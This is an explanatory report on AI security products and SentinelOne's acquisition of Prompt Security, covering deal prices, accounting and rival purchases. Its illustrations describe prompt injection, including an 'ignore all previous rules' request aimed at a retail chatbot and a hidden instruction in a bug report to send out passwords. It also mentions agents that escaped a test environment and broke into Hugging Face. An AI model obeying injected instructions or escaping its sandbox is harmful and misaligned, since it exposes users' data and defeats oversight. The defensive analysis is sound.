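# SentinelOne and the 2024–2025 acquisitions of AI security start-ups

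## What do AI security products protect against, and what is AI security posture management?

AI security products protect AI systems and people's use of them. Demand for these products grew as businesses adopted generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request. Between August 2024 and September 2025, several large cybersecurity companies, including SentinelOne, bought start-ups that make them.

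SentinelOne is a Californian company, listed on the New York Stock Exchange since 2021. It specialises in endpoint protection, software that guards laptops, servers and other devices, according to Morningstar's *SentinelOne Inc*. SentinelOne's *Form 10-K* (2026) reports revenue of $1,001.3 million and a net loss of $450.7 million for the year to January 2026. The company also sells Purple AI, an assistant that helps security staff investigate alerts. Purple AI is an example of AI for security, since it uses a model to defend a company's computers. AI security products defend the model itself, the data around it and the people typing into it.

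### The risks

The earliest worry was that employees would paste confidential text into outside chatbots. Doing so sends the text to another company, and the employer may never find out. The security firm Oligo (2025) gives the typical case of a developer copying sensitive code into ChatGPT.

Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval or knowledge. The term covers that developer's case, as well as any AI systems that developers set up themselves. *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)*, a guide from Wiz, a cloud security company that Google has since acquired, gives the example of someone deploying a model on a Friday afternoon, which makes the security team's spreadsheet of AI systems out of date. Wiz, which sells a product to address this problem, says 25% of organisations do not know which AI services they are running.

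Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it directly or hide it in something the model will read later, such as an email it is asked to summarise. According to the news site Claw Times, CrowdStrike, another large security vendor, found that attackers in 2025 injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency.

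Many companies download models from public sites instead of training their own. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when the file loads, so a downloaded model can itself carry an attack. According to Wiz's guide, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the best known of these sites. An attacker with access to the training data can also alter a model's behaviour without editing the model file.

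The newest worry is agents, AI systems that call tools and take actions on a user's behalf. Microsoft (2026) describes an internal agent with access to customers' transaction records. An attacker who takes control of the agent can get those records, and because the agent normally reads them, the theft is harder to spot than a direct query to the database. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects access-control weaknesses and prompt injection to be involved in over half of successful attacks on AI agents by 2029.

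The CrowdStrike and Hugging Face figures are counts of things that investigators found. The pasted code, the Friday deployment and the over-connected agent are plausible illustrations from vendors, but they aren't evidence of how often such things happen.

### Four jobs

AI security products do four jobs: discovery, supply-chain security, attack simulation and runtime security. Many products do several of these, and the start-up HiddenLayer lists all four in its entry on Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Application Security Reviews and Ratings*.

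AI security posture management (AI-SPM) continuously finds an organisation's AI models, data and services, and the misconfigurations and excess permissions that expose them. A model scanner checks a model file for malicious code and known vulnerabilities. In AI red teaming, testers or their software simulate attacks by sending hostile inputs to a system and recording which ones get through. A runtime guardrail inspects prompts, responses or tool calls as they happen, and can allow, alter or block them.

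| Job | When it acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI-SPM | Continuously, on the way systems are set up | The content of prompts and answers; AI in accounts that nobody has connected to it |
| Model scanning | Before a team loads or deploys a model | Tampering that matches no known pattern; how a clean model responds to a hostile prompt |
| AI red teaming | Before release, and at intervals afterwards | Attacks that nobody tried; changes since the last test |
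| Runtime guardrail | During use, on each prompt, response or tool call | Traffic that takes another route; attacks it fails to recognise; excess permissions behind the model |

A clean result from one job is therefore weak evidence about the others. A model whose file passes every scan can still follow an injected instruction, because it is designed to follow instructions in text. Red-team results also need careful interpretation, since a model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. Check Point's *Gartner® Innovation Insight*, a security vendor's summary of a Gartner note from January 2026, lists this variability among the reasons buyers find AI security tools hard to evaluate.

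### How AI-SPM works

The first step is an inventory. The software connects to a company's cloud accounts, often through the cloud provider's own interfaces and without installing anything on the machines. It lists the AI it finds: hosted services such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, models the company runs itself, training data, code libraries, and the accounts that can reach them. Vendors call this list an AI bill of materials. In Wiz's version, the security team can flag each technology as approved, unwanted or unreviewed. Microsoft's *AI security posture management* describes a tool that also scans source code and container images, the packages in which developers ship software, for weaknesses in the AI libraries an application depends on.

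The software then checks each item against rules. Wiz's launch examples were a model endpoint without encryption and a data scientist's notebook with a public internet address. *AI security posture management (AI-SPM)*, from Tenable, a company known for finding software vulnerabilities, also lists disabled logging and unencrypted training data. Such basic errors can be serious. Wiz's researchers discovered that AI researchers at Microsoft had exposed 38 terabytes of data through one misconfigured access token.

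Most findings look minor in isolation, so the software next links them. It maps which machines, accounts, models and data stores can reach one another, then searches the map for a route an attacker could follow. In Tenable's example, a publicly exposed model, sensitive training data and a software account with too many privileges together form a path from the internet to the data, though each might rank low on a list of alerts.

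The ranking depends on what an attacker could reach. Tenable scores a test model with synthetic data as a lower risk than a production model that exposes proprietary data, even if both have the same configuration error.

AI-SPM products mostly recommend fixes for people to make, such as revoking a permission, closing an endpoint or moving data, but they automate some. For agents, the recommendations can go beyond cloud settings. Microsoft's product checks which tools an agent has and how much it can do unsupervised, and recommends that a human approve the agent's actions when its autonomy and the risk of hidden instructions are both high. AI-SPM can therefore identify an agent that is vulnerable to prompt injection without reading any prompts.

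### Where the category came from

AI security posture management (AI-SPM) takes its method from two older kinds of product. Cloud security posture management (CSPM) looks for misconfigured cloud infrastructure, and data security posture management (DSPM) finds sensitive data and works out who can reach it. Suppose that outsiders can write to a company's storage folder. CSPM would report the open folder, and DSPM would report any personal data inside. AI-SPM would also report that a model trains on the folder's contents, so an outsider could change how the model behaves. This is useful, but it applies the old technique to new kinds of asset with new rules. Wiz's launch post presents much of its product this way, with three of the five listed features beginning with "Extending".

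Wiz says it coined the term AI security posture management (AI-SPM). SiliconANGLE's *Wiz adds AI security to its cloud protection line* (2023) covered the launch on 16 November 2023. In its press release that day, Wiz (2023) called itself the first cloud-native application protection platform (CNAPP) to include AI-SPM. A CNAPP is a bundle of cloud security tools that share one system, and competitors with similar bundles soon had the same feature. Palo Alto Networks, the firewall maker, announced general availability on 6 August 2024 in *AI-SPM Now Generally Available* (2024) and still described the category as emerging. Microsoft, Tenable and SentinelOne also sell AI-SPM inside their cloud suites.

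Vendors define AI security posture management (AI-SPM) differently. SentinelOne's annual report describes it as protection for models and pipelines on managed services, which a cloud provider hosts. Wiz includes models that customers host themselves, and now sells AI-SPM as part of a broader product covering the whole life of an AI application. Tenable's account of shadow AI extends to unsanctioned AI apps that employees use over the web, which would seem to include ChatGPT. Small (2026), in *Cloud Native Application Protection Platforms (CNAPP)*, a comparison of 15 vendors for the analyst firm KuppingerCole, credits Qualys with evaluating shadow AI use but notes that its product does not monitor the use of services such as ChatGPT. A claim to cover shadow AI may therefore refer only to AI that developers have put in the company's cloud, so buyers have reason to check each product. Small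 also finds that SentinelOne's product inventories AI services, models and training jobs across three clouds but does not support tracking where a model came from or managing it through its life.

The analyst firms have not made AI-SPM a market in its own right. Small treats it as one capability of a cloud security platform. Gartner's forecast of August 2026 divides spending on securing AI into four named segments, and AI-SPM is not among them:

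| Segment | 2026 spending, $ million | 2027 forecast, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 |
| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 |
| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 |

Gartner includes posture management in AI application security, which covers AI that a company builds for itself and also includes adversarial testing and runtime defence. Employees' use of other companies' AI belongs to AI usage control, which Gartner Peer Insights defines as discovering third-party AI tools and enforcing an organisation's policies on them. Gartner groups both segments under the term "AI security platforms", and in March Gartner (2026) predicted that more than half of enterprises would use one by 2028. The market doesn't fit these categories neatly. Almost half of the 2026 spending falls under "Other",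 so the table is a poor guide to what companies spend on AI-SPM or on any one of the four jobs.

A catalogue of 239 products that the security practitioner Zeltser maintains with Sounil Yu suggests why AI-SPM became a feature. Established vendors extended their tools to the AI assets that resembled what they already protected. The platforms on which AI runs are still infrastructure, so cloud security firms such as Wiz and Tenable began to cover them. Prompts, models and agents did not clearly fall to any existing type of vendor, so new markets formed around them, in which start-ups and established vendors compete. Almost half of the catalogued products now protect the data that passes through AI systems in use.

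### A chatbot with too much access

For example, a retailer might put a support chatbot on its website. The chatbot runs on a hosted model in the retailer's cloud and looks up orders through a service account, which is a login used by software rather than a person. To save time, a developer gave that account permission to read the entire customer database.

An AI-SPM product with access to the retailer's cloud would list the model, the chatbot's public interface, the service account and the database, and would label the database as holding personal data. It would flag the account's permissions as broader than its job requires, and perhaps also flag a missing guardrail. It would then connect these findings into a path from the internet through the chatbot and its account to the customer records, and rank that path near the top because the system is live and the data is real. Microsoft's published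 example similarly traces a route from an internet-exposed interface to an agent with sensitive data, and includes the source of the data and the steps for fixing the problem. The main fix for the retailer is to restrict the account to the signed-in customer's orders.

If nobody has made the fix, a visitor can type an instruction to ignore all previous rules and print the last hundred customers' addresses. The warning may have been on a dashboard for a month, but AI-SPM doesn't stop this request, because it reads settings and the prompt does not pass through it. If the model complies, it sends a query, and the database returns the addresses, as configured, because the account has permission to run that query.

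If the retailer had restricted the account, the same prompt would still have reached the model, and the model might still have complied, but the query could have returned only one customer's orders. Posture management limits the damage from a successful injection but does not prevent the injection. Some agents also need broad access to do their work. An agent that looks for fraud has to read everyone's transactions, so its permissions can't be restricted to one customer's data. Microsoft writes that a properly hardened agent "will prevent escalation" even when an attacker has found a way to manipulate it, which is too strong a claim for agents that need such broad access.

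Runtime guardrails intercept prompts, and AI-SPM vendors tend to sell runtime protection as an additional product. Microsoft's *AI threat protection* describes a separate service that identifies threats to AI applications in real time. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the AI Ecosystem from Data to Runtime* argues that AI security "cannot stop at just posture management", and pairs the company's AI-SPM with its runtime tools. SentinelOne also has both. Its cloud suite includes AI-SPM, and its annual report describes Prompt Security, which it bought in September 2025, as technology to secure AI "in runtime".

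## What did SentinelOne buy, what did it pay, and what came of it?

In August 2025 SentinelOne agreed to buy Prompt Security, an Israeli start-up, and completed the purchase in September. Prompt Security sells software that keeps an up-to-date inventory of the AI tools employees use and applies guardrails to those tools while they run. The software is meant to let employees use AI on terms their employer can accept. Prompt Security's chief executive, Itamar Golan, had worked at the security companies Orca and Check Point, and expected security risks to be the biggest obstacle to businesses adopting AI.

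### One prompt, from keyboard to log

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company has to answer a customer's angry letter. The handler pastes the letter into ChatGPT in a browser and asks for a polite reply. The letter contains the customer's name, a policy number and a description of a recent operation.

Prompt Security's software has to catch this text as it leaves. SentinelOne's post announcing the deal, *A New Chapter for AI and Cybersecurity*, describes browser extensions and a small program that runs on the computer, which the industry calls an agent, though it is unrelated to AI agents. This program can reach tools outside the browser, such as code editors and the command-line assistants that developers use. The product also connects to APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another, so it can cover applications the insurer has built itself.

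The software then identifies the tool. Prompt Security keeps a live inventory of thousands of AI tools and assistants, whether or not the employer has approved them. If the handler had picked an obscure letter-writing site instead of ChatGPT, the security team would see that site appear as shadow AI.

The software then compares the prompt with the employer's rules on sensitive data and checks it for attacks, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). The handler's prompt contains personal and medical details but no attack.

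The software then follows the rules the insurer has set. It can redact the sensitive parts, tokenise them (replace each with a stand-in), or block the prompt altogether. It can also show the handler a short message about what was wrong with the prompt, which SentinelOne calls inline coaching. Tokenising would suit this case well, because ChatGPT can write a polite reply to "Customer A" as easily as to a named person. The operation is harder to deal with, since the reply may need to mention it.

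The software runs the same inspection on the model's response as it comes back. It records the prompt and the response, with their context, in a log that the security team can search for audits and compliance checks.

Software can reliably find a policy number because it has a fixed format. A description of an operation is much harder to detect because it has no fixed format, and so is an injected instruction, which is ordinary prose that may differ little from a legitimate request. SentinelOne promises in its post to prevent both data leaks and prompt injection, but gives no error rates for either. Missed leaks and attacks matter, and so do false alarms. If the software blocks too many harmless prompts, the handler can photograph the letter and use ChatGPT on a personal phone, where the employer has installed nothing.

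### The gateway for agents

Prompt Security's second product was a gateway for AI that acts through tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers a tool or data source through it. The gateway sits between a company's AI applications and these servers, and it recognized more than 13,000 of them at the time of the deal. It intercepts every call, response and prompt template (a ready-made prompt that a server supplies), and it can allow, block, filter or redact what passes. It also gives each server a risk score that changes over time.

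For example, a coding assistant might use an MCP server to fetch bug reports. An outsider files a report with a hidden instruction to send the project's passwords to a certain address. The gateway might remove that instruction when the report comes back. If it doesn't, it might still block the passwords when the assistant tries to send them, but only if the assistant uses a tool behind the gateway rather than opening its own internet connection.

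The risk score would be of limited use against this attack. The bug tracker may be a reputable server with a good score, while the hostile text comes from a stranger who is allowed to write in it. Scores are better at keeping employees away from servers that are themselves malicious or badly made.

### The log as a risk

SentinelOne presents the capture of every prompt and response as an advantage, and it is useful to auditors. But it also creates a new store of sensitive information. People ask chatbots about their health, pay and disputes with managers, sometimes on a work computer, and developers paste in code and passwords. If a log kept the original text, it would hold the material the product is supposed to keep from leaking in one searchable place.

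An attacker who reached the log would gain more from it than from most single conversations. A tool bought to stop data leaks can also show a manager with legitimate access what an employee has been asking about. Prompt Security offered a version that customers could host on their own systems, but self-hosting doesn't determine who inside the company may search the log. A buyer would want to know whether the log stores text before or after redaction, how long it keeps that text, and whether anyone records the searches.

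### The price

Press reports put the price at about $250 million. In a filing of 8 September 2025, SentinelOne gave a figure of about $180 million in cash and shares. CRN's *SentinelOne Seeing ‘AI Advantage’ Pay Off With Platform Growth* had already used the $180 million figure while the deal was pending. SentinelOne then recorded a lower amount in its annual report, where the purchase has a fair value of $160.2 million:

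| Part of the price | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cash | 133.6 |
| SentinelOne shares | 17.2 |
| Options | 0.9 |
| Amount held back | 8.6 |
| Total | 160.2 |

The parts add up to slightly more than the total because of rounding. Buyers often hold back some of the price for a time to cover claims against the sellers.

The filed figures deserve more trust than the $250 million because a company can face legal consequences for a false figure in a securities filing. SentinelOne gave investors the figure of about $180 million that September. It recorded a purchase price of $160.2 million in its accounts, which is the right figure to compare with the assets acquired.

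The purchase was modest for SentinelOne on either figure in the filings. At the end of July 2025, outside investors held shares worth about $5.1 billion, roughly 32 times the recorded price.

### What the accounts suggest

SentinelOne recorded $131.3 million, about 82% of the price, as goodwill. Goodwill is the amount by which the price exceeds the fair value of the identifiable assets acquired, minus liabilities. SentinelOne valued Prompt Security's technology at $20 million, or about 12% of the price. The remaining $8.9 million is the value of the other identifiable assets, minus liabilities.

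SentinelOne therefore attributed more than six times as much of the price to goodwill as to the technology. One plausible explanation is that it was paying for the people who built the product, an early position in a growing market, and the chance to sell the product to its own customers. Accounting rules count all of this as goodwill. For example, a buyer can't list a team of engineers as a separate asset.

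SentinelOne expects Prompt Security's technology to have a useful life of two years. If it spreads the cost evenly, it will record an expense of $10 million a year until about September 2027. In the same month that it bought Prompt Security, it also bought Observo, whose software routes and filters security data, and it gave Observo's technology a useful life of five years. Because SentinelOne made both estimates at almost the same time, a difference in accounting habits is unlikely to explain the gap. SentinelOne seems to have expected Prompt Security's existing code to go out of date, or to need replacing, much sooner than Observo's.

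A short life would make sense for a product whose targets keep changing. In 2025 the main task was to monitor what people typed into chatbots. A year later customers were also asking about agents that run code and use credentials. A short life can also mean that SentinelOne planned to rebuild the product inside its own platform and retire the old code even if it still worked well. The estimate fits both explanations, and it doesn't measure how well the product catches leaks or attacks.

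The goodwill figure needs even more caution, because it is what remains of the price after the other estimates are subtracted. If the valuers had put the technology at $40 million, goodwill would have fallen to roughly $111 million without any change in what SentinelOne bought. Later accounts may not show whether the deal worked, either. Companies test goodwill for a whole business unit, so Prompt Security could disappoint without causing a write-down if SentinelOne as a whole were healthy.

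### Why an endpoint company wanted it

SentinelOne described its purchase of Prompt Security as a step from using AI for security to providing security for AI. It already had Purple AI and models that find malware, and Prompt Security added protection for the AI that employees of SentinelOne's customers were using.

Both companies' products run on employees' computers. SentinelOne already has software on its customers' laptops, where most employees type their prompts. SentinelOne said in its announcement that this would help it move faster on data loss prevention for generative AI, meaning tools that stop confidential information from leaving a company. Probably the best commercial argument for the deal is that SentinelOne could sell this function to customers who had accepted its software years earlier, while a start-up has to persuade each customer to install one more program.

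SentinelOne's AI-SPM seems more likely to be based on technology from PingSafe, a cloud security start-up it bought in 2024, than on Prompt Security's. The Prompt Security announcement covers tool discovery, data policies, attack prevention, support for many models and the MCP gateway, none of which involves checking how a company has configured its cloud.

By August 2026 SentinelOne's chief executive, Tomer Weingarten, was making a broader argument for runtime products. Weingarten told analysts that rules about what an agent may do are necessary, but that security software has to watch what the agent does because the harm happens when it acts. The example Weingarten gave was the July incident in which AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face (The Motley Fool, *SentinelOne (S) Q2 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Weingarten also said that static posture management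 was not enough for cloud security.

The incident supports part of this argument, since permissions and isolation can fail, and something then has to detect the attack. But it doesn't prove Weingarten's suggestion, later in the call, that runtime monitoring is the only way to govern AI. As with the retailer's chatbot, tighter permissions would limit the damage even if the monitor missed the attack. SentinelOne itself sells tools for managing AI permissions, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that monitoring is the only way.

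SentinelOne's product range has moved in the direction of that argument. The company now also offers AI red teaming and has connected its guardrails to Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. On 21 October 2026 it opened early access to Singularity Agentic Detection and Response. According to EconoTimes' *SentinelOne Opens AI Agent Detection Product to Early Access* (2026), this product finds a customer's AI agents and can detect or stop unintended or malicious actions.

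### Results so far

StatementDog's *SentinelOne Inc (S) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of the August 2025 earnings call, says SentinelOne expected Prompt Security to add little at first to its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscription contracts in force on a given date. SentinelOne also expected the purchase to lower its operating margin for the year by about 0.8 percentage points. That is roughly $8 million on revenue of about $1 billion, for less than five months of ownership.

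A year later, Weingarten said that ARR from AI security had tripled. That figure combines Prompt Security with Purple AI. Purple AI doesn't fit the usual meaning of AI security, because it would have customers even if none of them used a chatbot. Readers can't tell from the combined figure how much ARR comes from each product.

The combined business was also still fairly small. Weingarten expected it to become the company's next category with ARR of at least $100 million, so it had not yet reached that level. CTech's *SentinelOne’s $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples* describes it as considerably smaller than SentinelOne's established businesses. Total ARR was $1.218 billion at the end of July, according to SentinelOne (2026), so Prompt Security and Purple AI together made up at most about 8% of it.

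ARR that tripled to less than $100 million must have started below about $33 million and grown by less than $67 million. SentinelOne's total ARR rose by about $220 million over the same year, so more than two-thirds of the growth came from other products.

Another problem is that the comparison starts at the end of July 2025, but SentinelOne didn't own Prompt Security until September. If the earlier figure includes only Purple AI, part of the increase comes from contracts that SentinelOne acquired. Those contracts were small by SentinelOne's standards, but they could still matter when the starting figure was below $33 million.

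Weingarten said that Prompt Security was the company's fastest-growing product, but a small product can grow quickly by adding few customers. Sonalee Parekh, the chief financial officer, told analysts on the same call that percentage growth was more dramatic in the newer categories because the base was smaller. If the combined ARR were $90 million, Prompt Security could account for $15 million or $50 million of it and still be SentinelOne's fastest-growing product.

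The customer evidence is more specific, though SentinelOne chose the examples. Bell Canada selected Prompt Security for visibility, automated guardrails and compliance across its workforce. An unnamed aerospace and defence company replaced a competitor's products with SentinelOne's and bought AI security as part of the deal. Weingarten also said SentinelOne was winning customers for AI security alone and then selling them other products. Outside the company, Mike Cikos, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, said he had spoken to heads of security who liked Prompt Security because it wasn't tied to one company's models, but he didn't say how many.

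These sales could make the purchase worthwhile even if Prompt Security's own revenue stays low. If a customer comes for the guardrail and later buys endpoint protection, SentinelOne will count the later sale under endpoint protection. The reverse can also happen, with a long-standing customer adding Prompt Security to a larger contract at a discount. More than 10% of SentinelOne's ARR now comes from Flex contracts, which let customers take up different products over time. Dividing the revenue from such a contract between products presumably involves some judgement.

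So far the deal has not visibly changed SentinelOne's overall growth. ARR grew 23% in the year to the end of October 2025, according to the company's first results after the purchase (SentinelOne, 2025). Annual growth was 22% in July 2026 and 21% in October, when ARR reached $1.28 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SentinelOne Q3 2027* (2026). On the August call, Josh Tilton of Wolfe Research asked why, when executives sounded so enthusiastic, the company still expected the ARR it added over the full year to grow only by low to mid-single digits. Parekh replied that the ARR added in the first half was 22% higher than a year before, and that the company had raised its revenue forecast.

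SentinelOne's results of 3 December 2026 beat analysts' expectations. Revenue for the quarter rose 22% to $314.7 million, and the shares gained 15% in after-hours trading (Alspach, 2026, *AI Discoveries Create ‘Incredibly Urgent’ Threat To Encryption*). The article gives no figure for AI security. It attributes much of the quarter's success to SentinelOne's resale partners, and most of what it quotes from Weingarten concerns encryption. The adjusted operating margin also rose to 14.4% from 6.8% a year earlier, so the share price could have risen without any contribution from Prompt Security. SentinelOne gave no separate ARR for Prompt Security on the August call, so outsiders can't yet compare what the product earns with the $160.2 million that SentinelOne recorded for it.

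## How do the comparable deals differ from SentinelOne's?

At least five other large vendors bought AI security start-ups in the same period, and all five probably paid more than SentinelOne did. SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, whose main product monitors employees' use of other companies' AI, while most of the other start-ups tested or protected AI that their customers had built.

In the table, a filed price comes from the buyer's securities filings, an announced price from its press releases, and a reported price from outside estimates.

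| Buyer and start-up | Announced | Closed | Price, $ million | Basis of price | Main product job | Platform it joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, Robust Intelligence | August 2024 | By January 2025 | About 500 | Reported | Red teaming of models | Security Cloud |
| Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI | April 2025 | July 2025 | 634.5 | Filed | Model scanning and red teaming | Prisma AIRS |
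| SentinelOne, Prompt Security | August 2025 | September 2025 | 160.2 | Filed | Runtime guardrail for employees' AI use | Singularity |
| F5, CalypsoAI | September 2025 | Due by end of September 2025 | 180 | Announced | Runtime guardrail and red teaming for applications | Application Delivery and Security Platform |
| CrowdStrike, Pangea | September 2025 | September 2025 | 222.7 | Filed | Runtime guardrail for employees, applications and agents | Falcon |
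| Check Point, Lakera | September 2025 | Last quarter of 2025 | About 190 | Announced | Runtime guardrail for applications and agents | Infinity |

The Cisco figure is the least reliable because its source, the research firm Forrester, labels it an estimate. It appears in *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, which lists eight deals.

Outside estimates for the other deals have tended to be too high. CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* estimated the price at $300 million, since Check Point had not disclosed it. Check Point (2026) later put the cost at about $190 million in cash, net of the cash Lakera held. Forrester put the price of Pangea at $260 million, but CrowdStrike, which bought it, recorded $222.7 million.

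Part of the gap may come from how the price is defined. Buyers usually replace the unvested shares of a start-up's employees with awards of their own, and accounting rules treat much of the new awards' value as future pay. According to the accounts published with Palo Alto Networks' *Letter from our Chair*, the company issued $106.5 million of such awards when it bought Protect AI but counted only $27.1 million of them in the price. Counting all of them would raise the price from $634.5 million to about $714 million.

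SentinelOne's purchase was the smallest in dollars, but SentinelOne is a much smaller company than most of the other buyers. It spent the equivalent of 16% of a year's revenue on Prompt Security, while Palo Alto Networks and Check Point each spent about 7% on their acquisitions.

### Networks and firewalls

Each buyer added its start-up's product at a point where it already handled customers' traffic or ran software on their machines. That point largely determines which prompts the product can access.

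Cisco, which makes network equipment, bought Robust Intelligence, whose software automated the red teaming of models. Forrester describes the deal's purpose as model validation within Cisco's security cloud. In January 2025 Cisco announced AI Defense, which combines this testing with runtime guardrails. The combination makes sense because a test that finds a weakness also shows what a guardrail should detect while developers work on a lasting fix.

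Protect AI was best known for scanning model files for malicious code. A scanner reads the code without running it and looks for instructions that don't belong in a model, such as a command to contact an outside server. According to RTTNews' *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI* (2025), the start-up's technology and staff were to strengthen Prisma AIRS in scanning, posture management, red teaming, runtime protection and agent security. These areas cover all four jobs of AI security products.

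Palo Alto Networks says that Prisma AIRS 2.0 completed the integration in October 2025, three months after the purchase closed. Prisma AIRS more than tripled its customer count in the quarter to January 2026, to just over 100, according to Eberly in *Palo Alto Networks Advances Unified Security Platform in Fiscal Q2*. It must therefore have started the quarter with only a few dozen customers, a small number for a company with $9.2 billion in yearly revenue.

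Lakera sold a runtime guardrail that developers place between an application and its model. It also ran Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a model into revealing a password, which gave Lakera real attacks to learn from. Check Point, which like Palo Alto Networks became known for firewalls, turned Lakera's Zurich office into its research centre for AI security.

Check Point had owned Lakera for at most a few months when it announced in February 2026 that it was buying Cyata, which discovers AI agents on employees' devices and in online software and reports how they are configured. A guardrail in an application can't find agents that the security team doesn't know about, so Check Point seems to have needed a second start-up to find them. SentinelOne already had part of this capability through Prompt Security's live inventory.

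### Application traffic

F5 sells software and appliances that secure companies' applications and manage traffic to them. SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025) notes that the price was more than four times the funding CalypsoAI had raised, so the start-up had raised less than $45 million.

CalypsoAI's software attacks a customer's AI system with thousands of scenarios a month, produces a risk assessment and then applies guardrails against data leaks and policy breaches, according to CyberScoop's *F5 to acquire AI security firm CalypsoAI for $180 million*. It works with any model on any cloud, which matters to F5 because its customers run applications from many suppliers and may change models without changing anything else.

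F5 now sells the two halves as AI Red Team and AI Guardrails. It told investors at the time that it expected the deal to have no material effect on its revenue or operating results.

### Endpoints

CrowdStrike, which bought Pangea, is the closest comparison for SentinelOne because the two compete in endpoint protection. Pangea's software inspects prompts, responses and agents' activity for sensitive data and malicious instructions. Employers can use it to block public models while allowing internal ones, and developers can build its guardrails into their own applications. CrowdStrike sells the technology as AI detection and response, a name modelled on endpoint detection and response, the product category CrowdStrike helped to create.

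When it announced the deal, CrowdStrike (2025) argued that "AI doesn't live in the network" and that security therefore belongs on endpoints, in the cloud and around the accounts that people and software use, all areas where CrowdStrike already sells products. The argument is partly right, because a model running on a developer's laptop may send nothing over the network. But a network product can see traffic from devices without CrowdStrike's software, such as a contractor's laptop in the office, if it can decrypt the traffic.

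When the insurance company's claims handler sends a customer's letter to ChatGPT, SentinelOne's or CrowdStrike's software on the handler's computer can catch it. F5's guardrail would miss it, because the letter never passes through an application that the insurer runs. Visitors to the retailer's chatbot use their own phones and computers, so the retailer needs a guardrail in the application or in front of it. Prompt Security and Pangea can both provide one by connecting to the application directly, but SentinelOne and CrowdStrike then lose the advantage of already having software on the machine.

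CrowdStrike also promised to stop prompt injection and similar attacks with "up to 99% efficacy" and a delay of under 30 milliseconds, which few users would notice. The 99% is hard to interpret because CrowdStrike didn't say in its announcement which attacks it tested or how often the software blocked harmless prompts. Even if the figure is accurate, an attacker who made 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers may do better because they learn from their failures.

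### Why the vendors bought

According to Forrester, the buyers wanted experts with doctorates, a product they could sell soon, and early customers among the largest companies. Above all, in Forrester's view, they wanted to avoid being the only major vendor with nothing to offer in AI security.

The buyers' accounts give some support to the first motive. Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike both attributed much of their goodwill to the start-up's workforce. This is weak evidence on its own because CrowdStrike used almost the same sentence for each of the four acquisitions in its filing. The share awards are better evidence, because employees have to stay to collect them. In the Protect AI deal, $79.4 million of the awards that Palo Alto Networks issued depended on future work, about an eighth of the price. But the proportion was about a quarter when it bought the data security company Dig in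 2023. Keeping the staff mattered in the Protect AI deal, but apparently no more than in an ordinary purchase of a security start-up.

The accounts also put SentinelOne's figures in context:

| Start-up | Goodwill as share of price | Value of technology, $ million | Technology as share of price | Useful life of technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Security | 82% | 20.0 | 12% | 2 years |
| Protect AI | 81% | 70.0 | 11% | 5 years |
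| Pangea | 94% | 13.2 | 6% | 6 years |

A high share of goodwill like SentinelOne's is normal for these deals and common outside AI security. Goodwill made up 91% of what CrowdStrike paid for Onum, a data company it bought in the same month as Pangea, and 83% of what Palo Alto Networks paid for the cloud security company Cider in 2022.

The valuation method helps explain why the technology makes up so little of the price. CrowdStrike valued Pangea's technology by estimating the royalties it would have had to pay to license it. If a product will bring in $20 million a year for six years and a fair royalty is 10%, the technology is worth at most $12 million, regardless of its quality. This method usually gives a low value for the technology of a start-up with few sales, and the rest of the price becomes goodwill.

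SentinelOne's two-year useful life is unusually short. Palo Alto Networks used five years for every start-up in its accounts, and CrowdStrike used six or seven. Palo Alto Networks did use two years for the technology of QRadar, a product line it acquired from IBM in 2024. It valued that technology at $12 million and QRadar's customer relationships at $464 million, and it wanted those customers for its own Cortex products. One precedent from another company is weak evidence, but it slightly favors the explanation that SentinelOne meant to rebuild Prompt Security's product inside its own platform over the explanation that it simply expected the code to age quickly.

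Speed is a convincing motive for buying these start-ups. Palo Alto Networks says it had Protect AI's technology in its platform within six months of announcing the deal, and hiring a team to write a model scanner and a red-teaming product could easily have taken longer. Forrester expected these start-ups to be easier to absorb than most because they were small, had few products and mostly ran in the cloud. But Palo Alto Networks built the part that resembled its existing cloud products and bought much of the rest. It had been selling its own AI-SPM for almost a year when it completed the purchase of Protect AI, so Forrester goes too far in writing that vendors bought these capabilities instead of building them from scratch.

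The fear of being left out is harder to document, because no company would put it in a filing, but the timing of the deals is consistent with it. F5 and CrowdStrike announced their deals four days apart, and Check Point announced its deal the same month. In September 2025, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne each completed the purchase of one AI security company and one company that routes security data (Onum for CrowdStrike, Observo for SentinelOne). The timing could also mean that these rivals were hearing the same requests from the same customers.

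Forrester points to tight security budgets and the cost of operating in many countries as reasons for the start-ups to sell. Governments increasingly want data and staff kept within their borders, which a company with a few dozen employees can hardly manage in every market. CalypsoAI had major operations in Dublin, Lakera was based in Zurich and Prompt Security came from Israel, so all three had to find customers abroad to grow. A large buyer already has offices and sales staff in many countries. The prices must have helped too. An investor in CalypsoAI could expect a good return without waiting to see whether the company would survive once Cisco and Palo Alto Networks offered similar tools as part of a larger contract.

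### The size of the wave

Forrester puts spending on the eight deals in its table at more than $2 billion. The individual prices add up to between $2.55 billion and $2.6 billion. Two of those deals, Cato Networks' purchase of Aim Security ($300–350 million) and Tenable's purchase of Apex Security (about $105 million), are not in the table above.

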